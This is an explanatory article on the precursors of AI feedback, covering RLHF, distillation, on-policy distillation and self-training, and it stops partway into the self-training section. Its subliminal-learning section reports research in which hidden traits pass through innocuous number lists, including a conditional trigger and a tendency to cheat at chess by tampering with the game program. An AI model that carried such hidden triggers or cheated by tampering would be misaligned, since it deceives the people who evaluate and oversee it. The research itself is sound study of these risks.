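# Distillation, self-training and learned text metrics as precursors of AI feedback

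## What AI feedback is and what would make it new

AI feedback is a method of training a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, on judgements of its answers made by another language model or by the model itself. In most versions, these judgements replace ratings that developers would otherwise pay people to give. Researchers had trained models on other models' outputs and scores for years before the method had a name, and opinions differ on how much it changed.

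Suppose somebody asks a chatbot for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the chatbot writes two answers. Answer A names an app for the job. Answer B says that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. The developers want more answers like the better one, and in the first years of this kind of training, paid contractors chose which one that was. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, which includes the wifi question among its examples, used a language model to choose instead. They gave it the conversation, an instruction to pick the less harmful answer, the two options marked (A) and (B), and the words "The answer is:" to continue. Then they recorded the probability the model assigned to each option as the next piece of text. If the probabilities are 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B, both numbers go into the training data in place of a contractor's vote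 for B.

### From labelled examples to models that take instructions

Much of machine learning relies on labelled data, which are examples paired with the right answer, such as emails marked as spam or not spam. Training also needs a loss, a number that is small when the model's output agrees with the label and large when it does not. If a spam filter gives "spam" a probability of 0.8 and the label is spam, the usual loss is −ln 0.8, or about 0.22. If the filter gives only 0.1, the loss is about 2.30. The training program repeatedly makes small changes to the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, to reduce the loss.

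A language model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a text. Nobody has to label the data, because the text already contains the next token. This training produces a "base" model, which continues text well but answers people poorly. Lambert (2025) gives an example in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base model Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, a deadline in an internet gambling law and where 2009 falls in the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, answers in two sentences and stops.

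In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) attribute the problem to the training objective, since predicting the next token of a web page is a different task from doing what a user asks. The simplest remedy is supervised fine-tuning, which continues training with the same loss on a much smaller set of prompts and good answers. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model described in the paper, this set had about 13,000 prompts, and a team of 40 contractors wrote the answers.

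Fine-tuning is older than InstructGPT, but it used to prepare a model for one task at a time. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that each new task usually required thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. A model fine-tuned to translate couldn't follow a written instruction to grade summaries instead. The paper used GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, to show that a large enough language model could often pick up a task from a plain description and perhaps 10 to 100 examples in its prompt, with no change to its parameters. The results were uneven, and according to Lambert, models became dependable judges later, in the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

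This matters for AI feedback because judging which of two answers is less harmful is itself a task. To attempt it, an older model would first have needed labelled comparisons made for that task.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Supervised training requires somebody to provide the answer, whereas reinforcement learning requires only a reward, a number the model receives after it tries something. Training then makes well-rewarded choices more likely. The model is called a policy here because it is a rule for choosing actions. For a language model, the actions are tokens, and the reward is normally one number for the finished answer.

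The hard part is finding something that produces the number. Nobody knows how to write a formula for a good summary, or for a robot that scrambles an egg, an example from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). The researchers instead learned the reward from people. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games and picked the better clip, taking three to five seconds per choice. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. The researchers asked for comparisons instead of scores because people found comparisons easier in some of the domains, and the policy learned just as well from them.

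Applied to language models, this is RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback. It has three steps: collect comparisons, fit a reward model, train the policy. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used it for summaries of Reddit posts, starting from a model that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning. (Other accounts count that preparation as a step of its own and fold the collecting into the fitting.)

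To collect comparisons, researchers sample several summaries of a post and ask a person which of two is better. Stiennon and colleagues released a dataset of 64,832 such choices. The choices are noisy. On a subset of pairs, the hired labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another only 73%. Even careful people often disagree, so we should expect some mismatch between a machine's choices and theirs.

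The reward model is a language model with an extra output layer that turns a whole text into a single score. To connect scores with choices, researchers use a formula for paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two texts. If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2, the gap is 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the predicted chance that a person picks A is about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Because the prediction depends only on the gap, scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would also give 73%, and a score is meaningful only in comparison with another. Christiano and colleagues liken the scale to chess Elo ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. A gap of 1 in reward corresponds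 to about 174 Elo points.

The reward model is trained with the same kind of loss as the spam filter. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the labeller's choice. With the scores above, it is about 0.31 if the labeller picked A and about 1.31 if the labeller picked B. If the labeller picked B, training raises B's score and lowers A's.

To train the policy, developers have it answer fresh prompts, let the reward model score each answer, and use a reinforcement learning algorithm to make high-scoring answers more likely. There is a catch. The reward model has only seen certain kinds of text, and far away from them a high score may mean very little. A policy that trains hard enough for score alone can end up in exactly that territory, with rising scores and falling quality, which is what researchers call over-optimisation. Stiennon and colleagues therefore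 subtract a penalty from the score:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x)]

In this formula, x is the post, y is the summary, π(y|x) is the probability the current policy assigns to that summary, and π_SFT(y|x) is the probability the starting model assigned to it. The constant β sets the weight of the penalty. For a summary that is ten times as likely under the current policy as under the starting model, the penalty is 2.3β.

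People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the summaries that Reddit users had written for their own posts 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large with only supervised fine-tuning, the figure was 43%. Ouyang and colleagues found a similar result with instructions. Their labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the full GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger.

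People make judgements only in the first of the three steps. Bai and colleagues point out that in RLHF the reward already comes from a model and only indirectly from a person. The loss also doesn't depend on who made the comparison. When a contractor called two clips equally good, Christiano and colleagues split the label evenly between them. A language model's split of 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B can be used in the same way, and the loss for that pair is smallest when B outscores A by log 9, or about 2.2. In its basic form, RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback) is a small engineering change that uses a language model's comparisons in the first step and leaves the rest of the pipeline alone.

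### Three roles a model can play for another

AI feedback is a kind of machine feedback, meaning any training signal for a model that comes from a model's output or score. A model can supply targets, label data or score outputs, and each of these roles has a precedent in older practice.

Distillation supplies targets for training. A large model, the teacher, processes some inputs, and a smaller model, the student, learns to reproduce the teacher's outputs. The targets are often soft labels, which give a probability for every option instead of one right answer, so a picture might be labelled 0.9 cat and 0.1 fox. For text, Lambert gives a loss that penalises the student for giving a low probability to a token that the teacher rates as likely. The word is now also used loosely for almost any training of a weaker model on a stronger model's outputs.

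In self-training, a model labels data. Suppose a developer has a thousand labelled emails and a hundred thousand unlabelled ones. A filter trained on the thousand labels the rest, the developer keeps the guesses with the highest probabilities, and a new filter trains on these pseudo-labels as if they were true. The arithmetic can be identical to that of distillation, but a distilled student is meant to behave like its teacher, whereas a pseudo-label is a guess at a fact that nobody has checked.

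Learned metrics score outputs. Translation researchers wanted to know which of two systems was better without hiring raters every time. Older metrics count the words or phrases that a machine's text shares with a reference, which is a version written by a person. Stiennon and colleagues call ROUGE, the usual count for summaries, a rough proxy for quality. BLEURT and COMET are models trained on human ratings to predict the rating of a new text. Gehrmann (2025) argues in *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* that this is nearly what a reward model does. Both score the quality of generated text, but researchers use a metric to find a system's weak points and a reward model to change the system. BLEURT began as a metric, and within about a year researchers had tried it as a reward.

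AI feedback spans more than one of these roles. In the wifi case, the language model labels data, and a reward model trained on those labels scores outputs. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) add that fitting a reward model to a language model's preferences is a form of distillation, so the language model also supplies targets. They also try a version with no reward model, in which a language model rates each answer from 1 to 10 while the policy trains. AI feedback therefore probably has no single precursor.

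### Four questions about novelty

It is more useful to put the same four questions to each practice and see where the answers part.

The standard of quality may come from human raters, a reference translation, a teacher model's behavior, or a model's confidence in its own guesses. In the wifi case the source is mixed, since researchers wrote the instruction and a language model determined what "less harmful" meant for the two answers.

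RLHF typically records the standard for judging outputs in tens of thousands of labels, and Bai and colleagues complain that nobody can tell from so many labels what the developers wanted. An outsider can read an instruction in English and object to it, although reading it doesn't show how a model applies it.

A learned metric for translation needs training on ratings of translations before it can grade any. Lee and colleagues instead use an "off-the-shelf" language model, which has general training but none in comparing summaries. This difference is easy to overstate, because general training can include a good deal of human judgement. In one variant, for example, Bai and colleagues use a judge that had gone through RLHF.

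A method can have a new purpose even if its mechanics are old. Some developers of earlier methods wanted a smaller model, some wanted to make scarce labels go further, and some wanted quicker evaluation. AI feedback does save money. Lambert estimates that, as of 2026, a single human preference costs a dollar or more, while one from a model such as GPT-4o costs less than a cent. But Bai and colleagues were also thinking about how to oversee systems whose abilities match or exceed those of people, where paying more contractors might not help.

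People who weigh these questions differently will describe AI feedback differently. One view is that it is the old practices with a better model, which the nearly unchanged pipeline supports. Another is that it is a new way to supervise, since developers can now change what a model learns by rewriting a sentence. A third is that it joined two lines of work, one on metrics for generated text and one on teaching machines goals that are hard to write down. Gehrmann reports that citations between the two fields made up fewer than 10% of the total in papers from 2021 to 2025, which fits the third view, although researchers may have read more than they cited.

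## Distillation: training a model on another model's outputs

Distillation began as a way to reduce the computation that accurate models need. Training several models on the same data and averaging their answers reliably improves predictions, but every prediction then requires running all the models. In *Model Compression* (2006), Cristian Bucilă, Rich Caruana and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil trained one small neural network to imitate such an ensemble. According to *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021), the single network matched or outperformed the ensembles, some of which had thousands of simple components. *Born-Again Neural Networks* (Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier example from 1996, in which Leo Breiman and a co-author fitted one decision tree to the output of many trees.

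A network can learn more from another model's answers than from the correct ones. This is partly because the teacher model can label any input, so the student can train on data that nobody has labelled. The teacher's answers also contain information that a correct label leaves out.

### Soft labels and temperature

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, introduced the name "distillation" and explained what extra information a model's outputs contain. A classifier that recognises a picture of a BMW also gives a tiny probability to every wrong answer. The probability of a garbage truck is small, but it is many times larger than the probability of a carrot, and the difference reflects how the model generalises. Such small probabilities barely affect the loss, so a student could ignore the differences between them. For example, one handwritten 2 might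 get a probability of 10⁻⁶ of being a 3 and 10⁻⁹ of being a 7, and another 2 the reverse.

Caruana's group had avoided the problem by having the student match the teacher's logits, the raw scores that a network computes before turning them into probabilities. Hinton and colleagues kept the probabilities but softened them. They added a parameter T, the temperature, to softmax, the usual formula for the conversion:

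q_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit for option i and q_i is its probability. T is normally 1. Suppose a teacher computes logits of 5 for cat, 3 for fox and 0 for truck for a picture of a cat. At T = 1 the probabilities are about 0.88, 0.12 and 0.01. At T = 4 they are about 0.53, 0.32 and 0.15.

A student learns little more than "cat, possibly fox" from the first set of numbers. From the second it also learns that fox is about twice as plausible as truck, and how far cat is ahead of both. Temperature changes how much each logit matters to the loss, but it adds no information, because both sets come from the same three logits. If a student has the right logits for cat and fox but gives truck −2 instead of 0, its probability for truck is wrong by about 0.005 at T = 1 and about 0.054 at T = 4, so the mistake affects the loss much more at the higher temperature. The student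 trains at the same high temperature as the teacher and goes back to T = 1 afterwards.

If correct labels are available, the student can learn from them too. The full loss has two parts:

L = α · H(label, student at T = 1) + (1 − α) · T² · H(teacher at T, student at T)

H(p, q) is the cross-entropy, −Σ p_i log q_i, which reduces to the spam filter's loss when there is a single correct answer. The constant α sets the relative weight of the two parts, and Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results with considerably less weight on the correct labels.

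The factor T² keeps the two parts of the loss in balance as the temperature changes. Training follows the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each logit. Without this factor, the gradient of the soft part is (q_i − p_i) / T, where p_i is the teacher's probability. Raising the temperature also flattens both distributions, so q_i − p_i itself shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/T. The gradient therefore falls roughly as 1/T², and at T = 20 it would be about 400 times smaller. Multiplying by T² cancels this, so researchers can try different temperatures without changing how much the teacher influences training.

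The same algebra connects the method with the one from 2006. When T is large compared with the logits, exp(z/T) is close to 1 + z/T. If the student's logits z and the teacher's logits v each average zero for a given example, and there are N options, the gradient becomes approximately

(z_i − v_i) / (N T²)

Apart from a constant, this is the gradient of ½(z_i − v_i)², the squared difference between the logits. At very high temperatures, distillation therefore amounts to matching logits. At lower temperatures, training puts little weight on matching very negative logits. This could help if those logits are noise, or hurt if they contain useful information. In one experiment, students with at least 300 units in each of two layers did about equally well at any temperature above 8, while students with only 30 units per layer did best between 2.5 and 4. A very small student probably does better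 when it isn't trained to match every logit.

### What the first experiments found

Hinton and colleagues first tried the method on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 10,000 test images. A large network, trained on images shifted by up to two pixels, made 67 test errors. A smaller network trained only on the correct labels made 146, but it made 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's soft labels at T = 20. None of the small network's training images had been shifted, so the soft labels had apparently passed on some of what the large network learned from the shifted ones.

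They then removed every 3 from the student's training data. The student made 206 errors, of which 133 were on the 1,010 test images of a 3. Most of the errors occurred because training had pushed the constant that the network adds to its score for "3" far too low. After they raised it by 3.5, the student got 98.6% of the 3s right. They chose 3.5 because it gave the best overall result on the test set, so 98.6% somewhat overstates the student's accuracy. The student can only have learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities of "3" that the teacher gave to images of other digits. In a more extreme version, a student trained only on 7s and 8s still classified about 87% of all test digits correctly after a similar correction.

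The speech recognition test was closer to practical use. The baseline was a slightly outdated version of the model behind Android voice search, with about 85 million parameters, trained on 2,000 hours of English speech. It classified 58.9% of short slices of sound correctly. An ensemble of ten such models reached 61.1%, and one distilled model reached 60.8%, keeping more than 80% of the gain while needing a tenth of the computation to run. The effect on transcribed words was smaller. Both the ensemble and the distilled model reduced the share of wrong words from 10.9% to 10.7%.

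In all these cases, the teacher had learned from labelled examples of the same task, so the standard of quality came indirectly from people. The purpose of distillation was to save computation.

### Sentences as targets

Translation raises a difficulty that digits don't, because the output is a sequence of words and each choice affects the next. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, compared two ways of dealing with it. In word-level distillation, the student goes through a human translation and, at each position, matches the teacher's probabilities for the next word. In sequence-level distillation, the student should match the teacher's probabilities for whole sentences. The exact loss would require a sum over every possible sentence, so Kim and Rush replaced the teacher's distribution with one sentence, the most probable translation they could find. The recipe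 has three steps:

1. Train a teacher on human translations.
2. Have the teacher translate the training sentences again, using beam search, a procedure that keeps several promising partial translations at each step.
3. Train the student on the teacher's translations with the ordinary loss.

*Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Non-autoregressive Machine Translation* (2019) describes the method as standard distillation over sentences with the temperature close to 0, so the most probable sentence takes all the probability and the targets are no longer soft.

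The student learned more this way. The scores below are for English-to-German translation and use BLEU, which counts phrases shared with a reference translation. In greedy decoding, the model picks the most likely word at each step.

| Model | Parameters | BLEU, greedy decoding | BLEU, beam search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 221 million | 17.7 | 19.5 |
| Student without distillation | 84 million | 14.7 | 17.6 |
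| Student, word-level distillation | 84 million | 15.4 | 17.7 |
| Student, sequence-level distillation | 84 million | 18.9 | 19.0 |

With greedy decoding, the sequence-level student nearly matched a teacher that used beam search. It also ran about ten times as fast, at 1,051 words per second compared with the teacher's 102.

Kim and Rush suggest that a small model does better when it doesn't have to represent every acceptable translation of a sentence. Consistent with this, an ordinary student gave its greedy translation 0.9% of the total probability on average, while a sequence-level student gave it 16.9%. The sequence-level student translated better but fit human translations worse. Its perplexity, which is higher when a model gives a text lower probability, was 22.7, compared with 8.2 for the ordinary student. Language model training normally minimises this measure.

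They also had the teacher produce 35 candidate translations of each sentence and trained the student on the one with the highest BLEU score against the human translation. When they fine-tuned the teacher on translations picked this way, its BLEU score with greedy decoding rose from 17.7 to 19.6. Using an automatic metric to select which machine outputs a model learns from is a simple form of machine feedback.

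Sequence-level distillation needs only the teacher's text, so a developer can do it with a model whose probabilities and parameters are secret. This is probably why people now use the word "distillation" so loosely.

### Students that beat their teachers

A student can outperform a teacher of the same size, so distillation does more than copy. Furlanello and colleagues trained pairs of identical networks, in which the second started from fresh random parameters and learned from the first. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, all four of their DenseNet networks made fewer errors as students than as teachers. The smallest network's error rate fell from 18.25% to 16.95% and the largest's from 16.87% to 16.00%. The effect was less consistent on the easier CIFAR-10, where three of the eight students did slightly worse than their teachers. Two language models improved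 (the larger one's perplexity fell from 71.87 to 68.56), but only when the students also trained on the actual next words.

The teacher didn't have to be better than the student. On CIFAR-100, a DenseNet had an error of 17.69% after ordinary training, but 16.79% when it learned from a different kind of network whose own error was 19.08%. This matters for AI feedback, where developers may want to train a model that is stronger than the one judging it. The result is only weak evidence that this would work, though, because people agree on the right answers in CIFAR-100.

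Furlanello and colleagues altered the soft labels to find out what the students were gaining from them. They kept the teacher's top probability and shuffled the rest among the other categories, so the label for a cat might give "bridge" the probability that had belonged to "fox". All four students still beat their teachers, although by less than with intact labels, which suggests that the benefit doesn't come only from information about which categories are similar. In another test, they discarded the probabilities for the other categories and used the teacher's confidence only to weight each training example. This helped the two smaller networks but not the two larger ones. Soft labels therefore seem to help in several ways, and Hinton's explanation covers some of them.

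Later experiments found similar gains with other models. In *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023), students distilled from a language model of the same size scored higher than the 20.5% it achieved on school mathematics problems. *Teacher-student training improves accuracy and efficiency of machine learning interatomic potentials* (2025) reports errors about 10% lower in predicting the forces on atoms, but only after its researchers changed the loss weights during training.

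### Students that fail to copy

A student that outperforms its teacher must disagree with it on some inputs. Stanton and colleagues therefore distinguished generalisation, which is how well the student does on new data, from fidelity, which is how closely its predictions match the teacher's. They found that fidelity was often poor. With a small network and MNIST digits, the student gave the same top answer as its teacher more than 99% of the time, but with larger networks on CIFAR-100, agreement between a student and teacher of the same architecture stayed below 80%. Adding synthetic images raised agreement but lowered accuracy. When the teacher was an ensemble of three networks, and so contained information the student could not have learned alone, closer agreement went with slightly better accuracy.

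Agreement can also be misleading, since two accurate models often agree even when neither has copied the other. To check for this, Stanton and colleagues trained students on an unrelated teacher. Many of these students agreed with the original teacher nearly as often as its own students did.

Training didn't find a perfect solution, even though the teacher's own parameters were one when the student and teacher were identical in design. The students didn't match their teachers even on the images they had trained on. One student agreed with its teacher on about 79% of those images after 300 passes through the data, and on only about 83% after 5,000. A student that started from a mixture of random parameters and the teacher's final ones failed with 25% of the teacher in the mixture and succeeded almost completely with 37.5%. Starting from the teacher's initial random parameters made no measurable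 difference to agreement. Size didn't explain the mismatch, because it also occurred between identical designs. A shortage of data wasn't the main cause either, since the best of many ways of altering the training images reached only 86% agreement with an ensemble of five.

This work mostly concerns image classifiers, although Stanton and colleagues also found low fidelity in a test on film reviews. For language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) finds only a weak relationship between how often students agree with their teachers and how well they perform. A distilled model therefore can't be assumed to be a smaller copy of its teacher, and the same caution should apply to a reward model that learns from a language model's comparisons.

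### A prompt as the teacher

In late 2021, Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic used distillation without a second model in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They had written a prompt of about 4,600 words containing 14 invented conversations in which an assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate. A base model behaved much more like an assistant when this prompt was placed before every conversation. But the prompt used up some of the limited text the model could handle at once, and processing it every time wasted computation.

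Fine-tuning on the prompt isn't a good substitute. Askell and colleagues illustrate this with the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with the list in its prompt predicts 64 next. A model fine-tuned on the list doesn't predict 64 at the start of a new text, although it continues the count if the text begins one. Fine-tuning on a prompt changes the model's predictions about what texts look like in general, instead of giving it a situation to continue from.

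Context distillation trains the model to behave as if the prompt were there. The loss is

L(θ) = D_KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

C is the prompt, X is other text, p₀ is the original model and p_θ is the model being trained. The teacher is the original model with the prompt, and the student is the same model without it. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. For distributions p and q, it is Σ p_i log(p_i / q_i), which is 0 when p and q are equal.

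On many tests the distilled model did about as well as the prompted one, and the two produced similarly low levels of toxic text. But contractors preferred the prompted version about 53% of the time, which Askell and colleagues call weak evidence of a small loss from distillation.

The source of the standard matters more here than the result. Earlier teachers were valuable because they had more parameters, data or ensemble members. This teacher's only advantage was a text that two researchers had written without much preparation. The text also affected behavior that it never demonstrated. None of its 14 conversations showed the assistant resisting a harmful request, yet the models often avoided harmful behavior. Readable words had become a source of training targets, as they later were in the wifi example, but here they guided how answers were written, not how they were judged.

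### Teachers that score the student's own text

In all these methods, the student learns from text written by a person or a teacher. When the student is used, however, it continues its own text. If it makes an odd choice early on, it can end up in a situation that never occurred in training, and errors accumulate. On-policy distillation, which Agarwal and colleagues introduced for language models in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, addresses this by training the student on text it generates itself. The teacher scores each token the student chose.

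The score is a difference between two log-probabilities:

r_t = log π_T(y_t | x, y_<t) − log π_S(y_t | x, y_<t)

Here x is the prompt, y_t is the student's token at position t, and y_<t is the student's earlier tokens. π_T and π_S are the teacher's and student's probabilities for that token. If the student gives it 0.4 and the teacher gives it 0.8, the score is log 2, or about 0.69. If the student gives it 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the score is about −2.30. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) explains that the sign shows whether the teacher gives the token a higher or lower probability than the student does.

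To see why this works as a reward, suppose only two tokens are possible. The teacher gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the student gives each 0.5. The scores are log(0.9/0.5) ≈ 0.59 and log(0.1/0.5) ≈ −1.61. The student picks each token half the time, so its average score is about −0.51. Reinforcement learning makes the first token more likely and the second less. At 0.8 and 0.2 the average is about −0.04, and at 0.9 and 0.1, where the student matches the teacher, it reaches its maximum of 0. Going further lowers the average again, to about −0.11 for a student that always picks the first token.

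In general, the average score for a token is −D_KL(π_S ‖ π_T), so raising the reward and reducing the divergence are the same thing. The gradient of the average is

E[ r_t · ∇ log π_S(y_t | x, y_<t) ]

where E is an average over the student's own choices and ∇ log π_S is the direction that makes the chosen token more likely. Differentiating r_t itself adds another term, but it averages to zero because the student's probabilities always sum to 1. What remains is the basic rule of reinforcement learning, which is to change the probability of each choice in proportion to its reward.

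This divergence puts the student first, whereas the one in context distillation put the teacher first. Researchers call the student-first version the reverse divergence. It heavily penalizes the student for writing things the teacher wouldn't write, but not for leaving out some of the things the teacher would. *Muted Distillation* (2026) describes this as mode-seeking. The student tends to reproduce only a few of the teacher's patterns, somewhat like the translation student that settled on one translation.

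On-policy distillation is closely related to RLHF, which uses the penalty β log(π/π_SFT) to limit how far the model drifts from its starting model. Replacing the starting model with the teacher, setting β to 1 and removing the reward model's score leaves this penalty as the entire objective, which is the on-policy distillation reward for a complete answer.

The method is attractive in practice because the student gets a number for every token instead of one for the whole answer. The calculation can also take little compute. According to *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026), researchers can compare the two models over the whole vocabulary, over the student's few most likely tokens, or only on the token the student picked. The last option is noisier but correct on average, and most earlier work used it.

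Developers took up the method quickly. In October 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* described replicating results that the team behind the Chinese model family Qwen3 had published earlier that year. The company matched reinforcement learning's performance on reasoning tests at a fraction of the cost. Fu, Huang and colleagues cite public reports on two other Chinese models, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5, as further examples of the method or close variants. In July 2026, LMSYS (2026), which had added the method to a training framework named Miles, reported an experiment with no reward for correct answers. The teacher was a version of the student's model that reasoned more briefly, and the student learned to reason more briefly while maintaining its performance.

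Other papers change who the teacher is. *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a version with several specialist teachers, in which each question goes to the teacher for its subject. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) combines the method with context distillation: the student writes without certain background knowledge, and a teacher that has that knowledge scores the result. *Muted Distillation* applies the per-token score to agents that work over many turns.

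In on-policy distillation, a teacher model scores text written by the student, and the score serves as a reward. This resembles AI feedback, but the score measures only how likely the teacher would have been to write the text, not whether the text is good. A correct answer in an unfamiliar style can therefore score badly. An LLM judge can answer a narrower question, such as which of two replies is less harmful, even if it would have written neither.

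### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student may also learn traits that nobody meant to teach it. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning, and *Nature* published the work in 2026. They told a teacher model that it loved owls, then had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed anything that referred to owls and fine-tuned a student on what was left. The student then named owls as its favorite animal far more often than it had before the fine-tuning. The effect also appeared when the training data was code or written reasoning, and when the trait was a harmful tendency.

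Cloud and colleagues observed subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a teacher's traits from unrelated training data, when both models came from the same base model. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) notes that the effect disappeared when the base models differed, for example when GPT-4.1 was the teacher and a Qwen model was the student.

The finding has held up, with limits. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the animal experiment and added actors, politicians and chess moves. In the most extreme case, a Qwen student named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers after training on ordinary number lists, and in about 78% after training on lists from a teacher that preferred Trump. For pandas, the case they checked, a classifier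 could hardly tell the trait-carrying teacher's lists from a neutral teacher's. But the effect was weaker for chess moves than for numbers, it reversed for a few animals, and the model Ministral 8B showed almost none.

Transfer also depends on how the student is trained. Most of these experiments with open models use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the model and trains a small set of added parameters, whose number depends on a setting called the rank. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that transfer peaked at an intermediate rank and vanished when they trained all the parameters. The student also needed similar context in training and testing. One student named wolves 50.4% of the time when the test included the same standing instruction as its training, and 12.9% of the time without it, against 8.9% before any training. Nief and colleagues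 conclude that the transfer is fragile. Their experiments don't cover the GPT models in the original work, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed how its fine-tuning service trained them.

The most developed explanation comes from Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activations to shift its behavior. Blank and colleagues found that an instruction to love cats acts on the teacher much like such a vector, affecting which numbers it chooses as well as what it says about animals. When the student learns to reproduce the numbers, it acquires a similar vector and therefore the love of cats. Removing the vector from the teacher while it wrote the lists eliminated nearly all of the transfer. This also explains why the trait passes only between models that share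 a base model, since the internal directions of a different model represent different things.

Stanton and colleagues, by contrast, found that a shared starting point made no difference, but their networks shared only random initial parameters and then trained at length. In most subliminal learning experiments, the teacher is the student's starting model with one instruction added, so the two are almost identical at the start. This is closer to the case in which Stanton's students successfully copied their teachers.

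It is less clear where in the data the signal lies. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which shuffling the numbers within each answer destroyed the effect. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that, in very small models, 40% to 92% of the transfer survived when researchers replaced every number with a random draw from the teacher's distribution of first numbers. This replacement should have destroyed the order as thoroughly as shuffling does. Perhaps the signal takes different forms in different models.

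Dubiński and colleagues tested whether a teacher can pass on more than simple preferences through lists in which a developer would find only numbers. They trained one teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on that teacher's number lists answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and on none with men's names. They steered another teacher to cheat in a chess game that it could win only by tampering with the program. Students trained on its number lists tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

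Skills also transferred. A student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8% after it trained on answers to unrelated questions from a teacher that was good at counting letters. In the hardest test, the teacher had learned to predict the outputs of a small random network, a task that no model could have met before. Its student trained on unrelated text. When the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens at each step, its predictions explained 38% of the variation in the network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher's. When it learned from the teacher's text alone, they explained none, so the soft labels had again carried information that the chosen tokens didn't. A judge in AI feedback can also supply soft labels, but they cover two options at a time instead of a whole vocabulary, so each example can leak much less in this way.

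## Self-training: a model that labels its own training data

Self-training, in which a model trains on its own guesses about unlabelled data, is older than distillation. *Self-Training* (Amini, Feofanov and colleagues, 2022) traces the method to work by H. Scudder in 1965 and counts it among the earliest ways to learn from unlabelled data. Under some conditions, the model's guesses are good enough for it to learn new information from the unlabelled examples, even though it already knew whatever it put into the labels.

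### The algorithm

The basic version has five steps:

1. Train a classifier on the labelled examples.
2. Use it to label the unlabelled examples, and record its confidence in each label.
3. Move the examples that pass a confidence threshold into the training set, with the classifier's guesses as pseudo-labels.
4. Train a new classifier on the enlarged set.
5. Return to step 2, and stop when no examples are left or none pass.

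Apart from a standard penalty on large parameters, the loss in step 4 is

L = (1/m) Σ ℓ(h(x), y) + (γ/n) Σ ℓ(h(x), ỹ)

The first sum covers the m examples with human labels y, and the second covers the n examples with pseudo-labels ỹ. The classifier's prediction is h(x), and ℓ is the loss for one example. The constant γ sets the weight of the pseudo-labels. At γ = 1, a thousand human labels have the same total weight as a hundred thousand pseudo-labels, so each human label has a hundred times the weight of a pseudo-label.

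The threshold matters because, as Amini and colleagues point out, a classifier retrained on every guess at once would perform just like the old one. A low threshold lets in more wrong labels, but a high one relies heavily on a confidence measure that the classifier learned from very few examples. Some researchers fix the threshold in advance. Others accept the most confident share of guesses and enlarge it each round, or estimate the error rate at different thresholds and choose the best.

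To see where an improvement can come from, suppose a spam filter classifies each email by a single number. Ordinary emails lie between 0 and 3.9 and spam lies between 5 and 9, so no email falls between 3.9 and 5. The developer has labelled one ordinary email, at 1, and one spam email, at 6. The filter puts its boundary halfway between them, at 3.5, so it wrongly marks ordinary emails between 3.5 and 3.9 as spam.

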